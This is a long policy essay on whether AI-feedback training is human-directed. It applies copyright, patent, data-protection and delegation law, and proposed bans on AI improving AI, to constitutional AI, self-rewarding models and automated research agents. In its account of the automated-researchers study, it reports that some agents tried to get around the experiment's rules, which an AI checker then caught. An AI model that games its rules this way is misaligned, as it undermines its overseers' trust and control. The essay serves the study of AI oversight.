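Where approvers have the information, time, competence and willingness to refuse, their approval is real control, and the third premise supports the human-direction argument on that point. The premise gives much less support to the claim that humans direct the content of the labels. An approver can reject a model for being too deferential, but rejecting it doesn't identify which labels made it so or what they should have been. Someone still has to find the cause and then rewrite a principle, replace the judge or label the difficult cases by hand. If the developer repeats the run with the same judge and constitution, the new model will probably have much the same slant.

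## Legal tests for when a machine is only an instrument

The fourth premise of the human-direction argument is that whoever writes the principles, chooses the judge and approves the run directs the training. Lawyers have faced similar questions for more than a century, such as whether a photographer is the author of a picture that a camera made. Their answers differ between fields of law, which helps show what the premise leaves out.

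Nobody wrote these rules for AI training, and no court or agency seems to have applied one to a constitution or a judge model, so the applications below are only analogies.

### Copyright and the gaps in a prompt

In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, asked whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" to a human author or had itself conceived and executed the elements of authorship. The Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies his question to generative AI. Copyright protects only the expression that a human determined. The Office concluded that prompts alone don't give people enough control over expression, at least with the technology of the time, because a prompt conveys ideas and the AI system largely determines how to express them.

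The Office tried this by asking Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the spectacles and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt asked for. Gemini also had to supply the cat's breed, pose and expression, and it gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

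The reasoning comes from cases about people who hire other people. In one, an appeal court held that a non-profit organisation was not an author of a sculpture merely because it had the idea and gave the artist detailed suggestions. In another, a customer hired a printer to rescale and reprint a collection of maps, and gave instructions so specific that the printer only had to carry them out. The customer was the author because the printer's work was "rote or mechanical transcription".

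In AI feedback, the constitution corresponds to the prompt and the labels to the picture. A label such as "A is better" contains too little expression for anyone to own, so only the reasoning about control applies. Where the principles clearly favour one answer, the judge resembles the printer. This was true of at most about half of the comparisons in the datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied. For the rest, the judge would have to supply the decision, as Gemini supplied the cat's breed. On this test, people determined some of the labels and the judge determined the others.

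A defender might reply that developers revise a constitution until the model behaves as they want. The Copyright Office gives little weight to revision, because a new prompt only produces another chance result and effort alone doesn't earn copyright. Jason Allen is challenging that view in court. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and Mondaq reports that he compares the AI system to a camera. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that the case was still undecided in July. A win for Allen would slightly strengthen the human-direction argument, because it would give legal weight to repeated correction.

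The comparison with dice is also weaker for training than for pictures. Chance can heavily affect a single picture, but a developer wants a tendency across perhaps 200,000 labels. Chance mostly averages out over that many, though the judge's consistent way of filling gaps does not. The Office says that the issue is control, not predictability. Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and threw the paint himself.

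The U.S. Copyright Office also rejects "authorship by adoption", the theory that someone becomes the author of a machine's output by accepting it. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the Office the example of a person who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Buying the picture doesn't make that person its painter. Approving a finished model because it behaves well is similar. Although adoption can give a statute its authority, authorship in copyright depends on who made the work.

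People keep a claim to any part of their contribution that survives in the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing out of it, and an AI system turned the drawing into a realistic image. The US Copyright Office registered the work but limited the registration to the human drawing still visible in it. In AI feedback, the closest counterpart to the drawing is the human labels. A similar split in the 2022 experiment would credit people with the principles, the worked examples and the comparisons they labelled themselves, but not with the AI judge's labels.

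One might still argue that people must be the authors because a machine can't be. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), a federal appeals court ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had listed his "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture. The opinion, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, describes the author as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", wording that a developer would like.

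But the court never decided whether Thaler was the author, because he had given up the argument that he made the picture by making the machine (Bloomberg Government, *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit*, 2025). The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the courts nor the two federal offices have drawn a clear line on how much human contribution is enough. A picture can therefore lack an author. Similarly, a judge model's choices don't become somebody else's just because the model can't be a legal person.

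### Patents: a solution or only a goal

American patent policy uses language much closer to the human-direction argument. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases, and treats them as tools even when they generate ideas.

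However, the guidance calls every AI system an instrument, however sophisticated, because only a human can be an inventor under American law. The word describes the system's legal status, not how much of the work it did. A human must still have conceived the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research or experiment.

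How patent law's test applies to AI feedback depends on what one treats as the invention. Bai and colleagues conceived the method. But if the invention is the standard that decided the harmlessness comparisons, the wording of the principles matters. A principle against encouraging illegal activity comes fairly close to a particular solution, while "do what's best for humanity" and "make the next model more capable" only state goals. If an agent given such a goal works out the data, the scoring and the tests itself, it has done the part that patent law requires a human to do.

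In one respect, the patent test supports the human-direction argument better than the copyright test does. A customer remains the author only if the printer adds almost nothing, but an inventor remains the inventor even if the person who carries out the invention uses ordinary skill. This suggests that developers could check whether people of ordinary competence, given only the constitution, produce much the same labels as the judge. If they do, the constitution's writers had largely determined the labels. If those people disagree with one another, the writers had not, and the judge contributed something beyond the constitution.

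Recognising a good result isn't enough to make someone its inventor either. Under the guidance, a person who notices that a new plant is unique and reproduces it can't patent it unless they also contributed to its creation. Similarly, if a developer trains ten models and releases the best one, the selection alone doesn't show that anyone conceived the behaviour that made it the best.

The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that applied the joint-inventor test to people who worked with AI. The Office now uses that test only when several humans are involved. Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to a sports league telling referees what to concentrate on without changing the rules. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, but the new one encourages examiners to be more flexible. The Office also generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.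 Examiners may therefore seldom test whether the AI was only an instrument, just as nobody tests a developer's claim that its training is human-directed.

### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law addresses a different concern, that decisions no human has really made may harm people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include consent.

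SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decides whether to grant the loan. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract (quoted in the National Law Review). *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

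The court looked at what happened in practice, where a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. People at the bank might have been involved, but they were following the score. The court then sent the case back to Wiesbaden. Michalsons notes that the German judges there had to decide whether a national exemption allowed such scoring.

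Article 22 wouldn't normally apply to a preference label, because a choice between two answers about a neighbour's wifi has no legal effect on anyone. But the court's reasoning fits AI feedback fairly well. A loan officer can ignore a credit score, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm uses every score it receives, and no person reviews the AI judge's verdict before it changes the weights. On this reasoning, the AI judge makes the decision about each answer.

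The person who approves the run doesn't change that, because she decides whether to use the model, not which answer should have won. A developer could change it by sending comparisons to people who regularly overturn the AI judge's decisions. A record of how often they did so would be much stronger evidence than a policy allowing them to.

### Delegated power and the intelligible principle

The rules on delegation in American administrative law give the human-direction argument its best support. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, but Congress can't settle every detail, so it lets agencies fill in the rest. It may do this only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which means making the general policy and the limits of the agency's power clear enough that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give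 more guidance when the power affects the whole economy than when it covers something narrow, such as the definition of a country grain elevator.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) shows how the rule works. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect an amount "sufficient" for the purpose. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance because it identifies whom the fund should help and restricts it to services that are essential, affordable and already widely used.

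This is a generous standard. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two times the Supreme Court has used it to strike down a statute, both in 1935. The 2022 principles would probably pass, and the long documents that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish should pass easily. "Prefer the better response" should still fail, since it states no policy and sets no limits. "Do what's best for humanity" is doubtful because it names a general aim, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an AI judge had followed it.

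But passing the test wouldn't show that the people who wrote the principles made the decisions, because the doctrine establishes that Congress may leave the choice to somebody else. For example, the FCC proposed a charge of 25.2 percent for the first quarter of 2022, and nobody would say that Congress chose that number.

The challengers in the same case also said that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures of a private company, which calculates the revenues and expenses that determine the charge. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it doesn't matter how often the FCC changes the figures, because they can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". If that rule governed AI feedback, a developer could rely heavily on its power to refuse a training run as evidence that the training was human-directed, even if it never used that power.

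In SCHUFA, as in the American case, people nearly always followed figures from somebody else. The European court concluded that the score was the decision, while the American court concluded that the officials were still in charge. The European judges were protecting the person affected by the decision, who gains little from a human who always agrees with the computer. The American judges were asking whether the government had lost its power to decide, and it can keep that power if officials are able to refuse the figures, even if they rarely do.

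The FCC's arrangement also has safeguards that AI feedback mostly lacks. The company submits its expense estimates at least 60 days before the quarter begins, and the FCC can revise them before it sets the charge. Whoever approves a training run seldom gets the chance to revise the labels before they are used. The company also may not make policy, and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation. In the usual AI feedback pipeline, the AI judge picks an answer in such cases without consulting anyone.

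Developers could copy that rule by having the judge refer unsettled comparisons to people. If the 2022 harmlessness comparisons had resembled the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, roughly 90,000 to 110,000 of the 182,831 would have gone to human raters. Referring only the comparisons on which principles conflicted, and not those to which no principle applied, would reduce that to between 25,000 and 30,000. A large company could afford this, and people would then decide comparisons that the text doesn't settle. But the judge would have to recognise when a principle is unclear, which itself requires interpretation.

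### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define when people control what a machine does. Much of this work began with autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep "meaningful control" but not on what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and they intend the conditions to cover other machines too, such as self-driving cars.

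They reject the idea that a human "in the loop" is enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They also don't require anyone to make the final decision at the last moment. People who did their work much earlier, such as designers, can exercise control, so the distance between writing a constitution and labelling a pair of answers isn't a problem in itself.

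The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, and to respond correctly if those reasons or facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

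A judge model can have the same fault. It might pick the right answer in every check because the right answers happened to be longer. To test for tracking, the developer can keep the judge the same, change the instructions and see whether the labels change as the writers intended. For the judge that favoured referrals to a professional 70 percent of the time, the developer could rewrite the principle to ask for an even split. If the share falls to about 50 percent, the judge is tracking the writers' reasons on this point. If it stays near 70 percent, something else is determining the labels.

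Tracking is a less strict test than copyright because it allows discretion. An AI judge can decide a case that nobody foresaw and still be under human control, provided it decides for the writers' reasons, even if those reasons are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a weapon to be under human control when a commander deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, because it does what the commander wants.

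The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail without bad intentions. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody meets both requirements.

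An AI company could easily end up in this position. The people who wrote the constitution would know what they meant, the engineers would know where the judge behaves oddly, and the executive who signs off would know that the company will answer for the result. The first three premises of the human-direction argument would then be true, yet no single person would both understand the judge and feel answerable for its decisions. If this account of control is right, the fourth premise is false as it stands, because people can do all three things without having meaningful control.

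### Responsibility for an act and authorship of its content

The table applies each test to two constitutions, a detailed one and one whose only principle is to do what's best for humanity. The verdicts are rough and depend on the analogies above.

| Test | What matters | Detailed constitution | Single principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Whether people determined the expression | Human work in part | Hardly any human work |
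| Patents | Whether a person conceived a specific solution | Probably, where the text is specific | No, only a goal |
| SCHUFA | Whether the outcome follows the machine's score | The judge decides | The judge decides |
| Intelligible principle | Whether the policy and its limits are clear | Passes | Doubtful |
| FCC's approval of private advice | Whether the advice needs an official's say-so | Passes for the model, not for each label | The same |
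| Meaningful human control | Whether the system tracks human reasons and someone understands and answers for it | Depends on checks and staff | Harder to show |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the rules' different purposes. A copyright or patent gives someone an exclusive right, so it is reasonable to require that they contributed what they want to own. Article 22 exists to protect people from unexamined automated decisions, and a human who decides in name only would defeat that purpose. Delegation rules have to keep power with officials while letting the government function, so courts accept very broad instructions.

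Responsibility for an act often requires much less than authorship of its content. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of liability need only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually also needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A developer that sets up AI feedback and sells the resulting chatbot would meet the causal requirement whatever its constitution contains. Whether anyone at the developer had the knowledge needed for criminal responsibility would depend on what the staff understood about the AI judge.

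The non-profit that commissioned the sculpture didn't become its author by making detailed suggestions. But if it had put the finished statue on a loose base and the statue had fallen on a visitor, it might well have had to pay damages, even though the artist had chosen the shape of the hands. Authorship and responsibility are separate questions, but the fourth premise treats setting the terms of the work as if it settled both. Setting the terms is a good reason to hold a developer responsible for its model, but it doesn't show who decided that one refusal was kinder than another.

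## How proposed bans on AI improving AI would classify AI feedback

Legislators and campaigners have proposed several ways to ban or monitor AI systems that improve AI systems. The proposals use quite different tests, and none seems to mention constitutions or judge models. How each would classify AI feedback therefore depends on a few phrases that the drafters probably chose with other dangers in mind.

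### Tests based on what people did

The IDAIS statement comes closest to the human-direction argument. It would forbid AI systems from being able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It requires both, so a developer that approved a run and left everything else to AI systems would violate it. But the statement doesn't define assistance or set a minimum for it. Writing sixteen principles and thousands of prompts surely counts. Paying for electricity shouldn't, even though training requires it, but cases between these two are unclear.

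The words "able to" matter just as much, because they make this a test of what a system can do. A judge that only picks A or B can't start a training run or change weights, so it can't improve anything without people, however many labels it supplies. On this reading, nearly all AI feedback would clearly be allowed. A system that could improve a model entirely on its own would be banned, even if it had always waited for permission. The statement also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by calling the trained model a different model from the judge.

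The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add conditions to the agreements that some developers sign with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to have their models tested before release. The agency's director could sign such an agreement for a frontier model only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to research or develop that model. The disclosure might include any metric the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of this AI use took place "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. The bill would not ban anything, and it would place no obligations on developers that sign no agreement.

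Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the bill in August 2026. PRIA's page *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* tracks it as H.R. 10180 and shows no votes so far. In his office's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), Harrigan presents it as a way to follow developments without new mandates. Whitesides is more worried, and in his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he warns against letting "machines train machines" and says evaluators should know who is really training these models. A developer could reply that people are, since they wrote the constitution, but that wouldn't change the developer's estimate because the bill is about review and doesn't mention direction.

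AI feedback is a use of AI in development, so the bill would cover it, but the bill doesn't define "human review". If review means that a person judged the comparison, 57 percent of the comparisons behind the preference model in the 2022 experiment went unreviewed. If the developer counts the scores given during reinforcement learning instead, the figure is 100 percent, because the preference model produced all of them. If approving the run counts as review, the figure is zero. The developer would have to describe the method, so an evaluator could at least see which figure it had picked.

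### Tests based on the system or the research

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI for avoiding human extinction, includes the condition "No AIs improving other AIs". When a reader on an internet forum called this too onerous, the plan's authors replied that it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation, and not to AI or other code that people write by hand. They thought this kept the burden low, since most software falls outside the definition.

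The reader then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, because gradient descent, an optimisation method, finds the weights of such models. It seems that it would. A judge model and the model it trains are both found systems, so AI feedback appears to be exactly what the condition forbids, regardless of who wrote the principles. The preference model in ordinary RLHF is also a found system, and its scores improve another model, so read literally, the condition covers RLHF too, despite its tens of thousands of human labels. However, the forum reply is only a short gloss on the policy, and a regulator might well interpret "improving" more narrowly.

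Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is harder to interpret because only a summary seems to be public. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, describes a ban on recursive self-improvement and on models that "on their own" alter their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan had not seen the bill in late September.

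The summary doesn't define recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* offers a working definition in which an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The 2022 method doesn't fit this definition well, because it ran once with a fixed judge and was meant to make the model less harmful, which is arguably not a gain in capability. If Congress adopted something like this definition, a developer could defend ordinary AI feedback without mentioning that humans wrote the constitution.

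The second half of Khanna's ban is closer to this argument's subject, because a model that rewrote its own constitution and trained on the result would be changing its core objectives. When Claude models drafted parts of Anthropic's constitution, people decided what to keep, so those models weren't acting "on their own" in the summary's phrase. Khanna also wants the approval to come from a government agency, so a signature inside the company, which is all the third premise requires, would not be enough.

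*Article VIII* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would restrict certain AI research whether a human or an AI does it. It covers improvements to the methods for creating frontier models if they would raise the models' capabilities or make AI development more efficient. It also covers other research, such as the design of better AI chips and decentralised training methods. An international body would classify each restricted activity as Controlled, which means that governments monitor it, or Banned.

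This oddly separates inventing an AI feedback method from using one. Constitutional AI let developers do without tens of thousands of human labels, so inventing it for a frontier model would probably have counted as restricted research. This article doesn't cover running the same method again, because that doesn't improve any method.

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also wouldn't depend on whether humans direct the training. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. The Act would prohibit a model that surpassed human intelligence even if humans wrote the constitution used to train it.

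### Four cases under five texts

The table applies the texts to four cases. The first is constitutional AI as Bai and colleagues ran it in 2022. The second is DeepSeek's judge, which writes its own principles for each item it judges. The third is a self-rewarding model, which repeatedly judges its own answers and trains on the results. The fourth is a team of AI agents that devise training methods, as in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). "Not addressed" means that the available wording is not enough to reach a verdict. The verdicts assume that each case involves a frontier model, because the monitoring bill and the relevant part of Article VIII cover only those models.

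| Case | IDAIS | *A Narrow Path* | Khanna summary | Monitoring Act | Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Allowed | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Disclosed on request | Inventing it restricted; reuse not addressed |
| Judge that writes its own principles | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Not addressed | Disclosed on request | Inventing it restricted; reuse not addressed |
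| Model that judges itself | Depends on "assistance" in later rounds | Probably banned | Probably banned | Disclosed on request | Inventing it restricted; reuse not addressed |
| Automated researchers | Depends on "assistance" | Probably banned | Depends on "recursively" | Disclosed on request, and tested for | Restricted if capability or efficiency improves |

Only the IDAIS column depends much on the facts behind the human-direction argument. The argument is irrelevant under *A Narrow Path* and Article VIII. Under the monitoring bill, it might affect how a developer counts, but not whether the developer has to answer. It could matter a good deal under Khanna's bill if the final text bans only improvement that models carry out "on their own", because lawyers would then have to argue about what those words mean.

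The Khanna column also treats two similar-looking methods differently. DeepSeek's judge supplies its own standards, which gives it a lot of discretion, but the summary doesn't mention a model that sets standards for training a different model. Although a self-rewarding model may apply a rubric that people wrote, it repeats the loop with an improved judge, and "recursively" most naturally describes that repetition.

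### A written goal and a signature

The human-direction argument would exempt far more than AI feedback. Its fourth premise implies that people would be directing even the agent imagined in the first section, whose only instruction was to "make the next model more capable". A ban with that exemption would stop only systems that nobody had authorised. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built something less alarming but similar enough to test the argument on.

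They chose ten faults that AI models show, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each fault, they picked three to five benchmarks and a small open-weight model to repair. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on that fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read other agents' survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and built the training data. It could train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the others and started again.

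People also chose the formula for success. For each benchmark *b*, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that starts at 0.60 and ends at 0.80 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the *n* benchmarks:

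$$S = \Bigl(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \text{closed}(b)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

People ruled out narrow fixes by multiplying the results, so that a zero on any one benchmark makes the whole score zero. One set of benchmarks tests whether users can trick a model into harmful answers by using a string of odd characters, roleplaying or rewording the request. A method that closed half the gap on the first two and none on the third would average 0.33, but multiplying makes its score zero.

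| People set | Agents devised |
|---|---|
| The ten faults and what counts as each | The survey of earlier research |
| The benchmarks, including a hidden one | Which method to try next |
| The scoring formula and a check that general ability didn't fall | The training objective and the code |
| Bans on copying stronger models and on using test data | The training data |
| The time, the hardware and the models | A short paper explaining each method |

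People had approved the overall arrangement, but they didn't have to approve each experiment because an AI system did that. A Claude model read each agent's code and decided whether it obeyed the rules, and another checked that the agent's paper described the code accurately. The scoring program rejected anything that hadn't passed. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all, and the check was needed because some agents tried to get around the rules.

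For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on each of the seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results.

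The researchers gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups of runs did about equally well. So a developer has little practical reason to supply more human guidance than a rule demands, particularly when an agent costs about $4 an hour and the human researchers cost $150. If a rule required "assistance" without saying how much, developers would probably provide very little.

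In the last experiment, the pairing of researcher and subject was closer to the one that worries legislators. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This time the agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

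All of this satisfies the first three premises, because people wrote down the goal, chose the models that would do the work and the judging, and approved the project. The fourth premise then implies that people directed the training. If human direction is enough to exempt training from a ban on AI improving AI, the ban wouldn't apply to AI agents that design the training of a model stronger than themselves, and it is hard to think of anything a company would do on purpose that the ban would cover.

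A defender can accept this and reply that perhaps such a ban should only stop systems that nobody authorised, which is how one could read the IDAIS statement. That position is consistent, but it protects people from only one of the dangers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the possibility that an AI researcher sabotages its work, and argues that honest work can go wrong too. The results may look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, so developers wrongly believe they have made the next model safe. An authorised project can fail in this way as easily as an unauthorised one, and the signature authorising it is then part of the problem because it records unjustified confidence.

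Chen, Wen and Kirchner answer that their task is comparatively safe to automate because fixed tests, and not someone's impression of the research, decide whether a method works. That gives the defender a better reply. A set of benchmarks contains much more human judgment than a bare goal does. Some of them score answers by fixed rules, so the people who built them had decided in advance what would count as a good answer. On that measure the automated researchers may have worked under closer human direction than the judge in 2023 that had only "do what's best for humanity" to go on, even though they did far more of the work. (Other benchmarks use an AI judge, and the experiment on Opus 4.8 relied on an automated audit, so the reply is weaker there.)

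But this reply depends on the tests that people built, and the four premises don't mention tests. It works for this project by adding a condition about how much of the standard was set by people, and a defender needs the same condition for AI feedback. Without that condition, the argument gives the same result for the agents with their benchmarks as for an agent with a one-line instruction.

### Rules that would catch routine safety training

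A strict test could count any training signal from an AI system as AI improving AI. Researchers' terminology gives this some support. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) includes a table of the meanings of "self-improvement", which lists constitutional AI and RLAIF under self-evaluation, next to self-rewarding models. According to the paper, the system can learn its weights, training data and objective in methods of this type, while people still determine the architecture and most of the code.

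The same table shows why a legislator shouldn't borrow the term "self-improvement" without defining it. The first kind of self-improvement it lists is ordinary training, in which a model updates its weights on data that people supply, so banning everything in the table would ban machine learning. Later rows include systems that redesign every part of themselves, which Weston and Foerster still considered theoretical when they wrote. They also describe AI judges as standard building blocks for frontier models, so even a ban on AI judges alone would affect every large developer.

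A ban on AI judges would heavily burden safety work. A developer can train a model to write better code by running the code and seeing whether it works, without an AI judge. No such test exists for a reply to a suicidal teenager, so training of that kind needs a person's judgment or a model's. A law meant to reduce risk could therefore have the perverse effect of slowing the training that makes models kinder and more honest, without affecting much of the training that makes them more capable.

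A large company could pay people to do the judging instead. But in the 2022 experiment, the people who labeled answers for harm often favored evasive ones, and human raters can't easily replace a pipeline in which AI also writes the prompts and rewrites the answers.

One commenter on *A Narrow Path* doubted that a rule against AIs improving other AIs was worth including in a safety plan, arguing that it would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to do much. AI feedback illustrates this dilemma. A rule that permits AI feedback because people wrote the principles would also permit automated researchers. Stopping those researchers by banning any training in which an AI system supplies the signal would also ban the training that taught chatbots to decline requests politely.

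Article VIII avoids part of this problem because it classifies research by its effect. A method that only made models more honest would fall outside its first category, whoever devised it. But the agents that worked on Opus 4.8 used two or three orders of magnitude less data than published open-weight projects use for the same stage. A method that needs so little data arguably makes AI development more efficient, which would put it back in that category. The body that administers the treaty would have to decide such cases one by one, and the draft allows it to do so and to change the categories.

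### Grading how closed the loop is

The dilemma comes mostly from asking for a yes or no answer. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues (a different Chen) offer a three-level scale, which they call loop closure. A human *in* the loop reviews each change, a human *on* the loop audits only the outcomes, and a closed loop runs with no human review.

A regulator could set different rules for the three levels, perhaps none for the first, disclosure and sampling for the second, and a licence requirement or a ban for the third. Ordinary AI feedback would fall at the second level, where the survey places nearly all of its papers. The automated researchers belong there too, since an automatic score guided them and people looked at the outcome. A law couldn't rely only on a scale that puts the 2022 experiment and a team of 48-hour research agents at the same level.

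The survey's other scale separates them by what each system improves: its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process. Constitutional AI with a fixed judge improves a model's weights. A self-rewarding model also improves its evaluator, and the automated researchers do the research. A rule could use both scales, requiring only a human on the loop when AI feedback changes one model's manners, but requiring a person to review individual changes when a system alters its own judge or designs training methods. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator the most consequential combination, and they find few such systems so far.

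Even together, the two scales leave something out, as the survey notes. Both take the objective as given, so they record who checks an improvement against the current standard, but not whether that standard is still the right one or how much of it people wrote. A developer with a one-line constitution would get the same grade as one with an 84-page constitution.

Reporting could fill some of that gap. The monitoring bill calls for a single estimate of AI use without human review, which a developer could raise from zero to 100 percent by changing what it counts. Separate figures for the prompts, answers, labels and training methods would be more useful, along with the share of each that a person had read and the share that a person had changed. For the 2022 experiment, a developer could provide most of these figures from its records. They wouldn't settle whether people directed the training,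 but they would make it possible to compare two projects, and a regulator could see if a share fell from one model to the next.

A regulator would still need to know what level is dangerous. In June comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, and that the framework left federal evaluators to develop one later with the companies they would be evaluating. The same objection applies to any threshold on a graded scale, but less to plain disclosure, which only requires counting.

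None of the texts above seems to propose limiting the number of cycles that can go by without new human input, but such a limit would fit the way errors build up. Suppose that the authors of a constitution would choose the more cautious of two acceptable answers half the time, and the first judge chooses it 54 percent of the time. The model it trains becomes the next judge and leans another four points the same way. After five rounds the share is 70 percent, although no single round looked alarming. If people relabelled a sample after every second round and corrected the judge back to an even split, it would never get past 58. (The numbers are invented, and a real loop wouldn't drift so evenly.)

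The survey describes some evidence that a little outside input can help a lot. In one study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work over ten rounds. Without anything external to check against, they mostly reworded themselves, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent. It rose again after a single verification step in the third round. The study didn't train any weights, however. For training, the survey finds that fully closed loops tend to degrade, but nobody has established how little outside input is enough. A legal limit of two or five cycles would therefore be a guess.

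The limit would also need to define new human input. If a signature counts, the rule still leaves open whether so little human involvement makes the training human-directed. A developer could also comply by changing one adjective between rounds if rewording a principle counts. Fresh human labels on the latest model's own answers would be harder to fake, especially if the labelers didn't see the judge's choices first.

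A limit on cycles would miss the automated researchers almost entirely. Their 1,601 methods came from agents whose weights never changed, and each method started from an untrained copy of the target model. No improved model then improved another, so by this count there were zero cycles.
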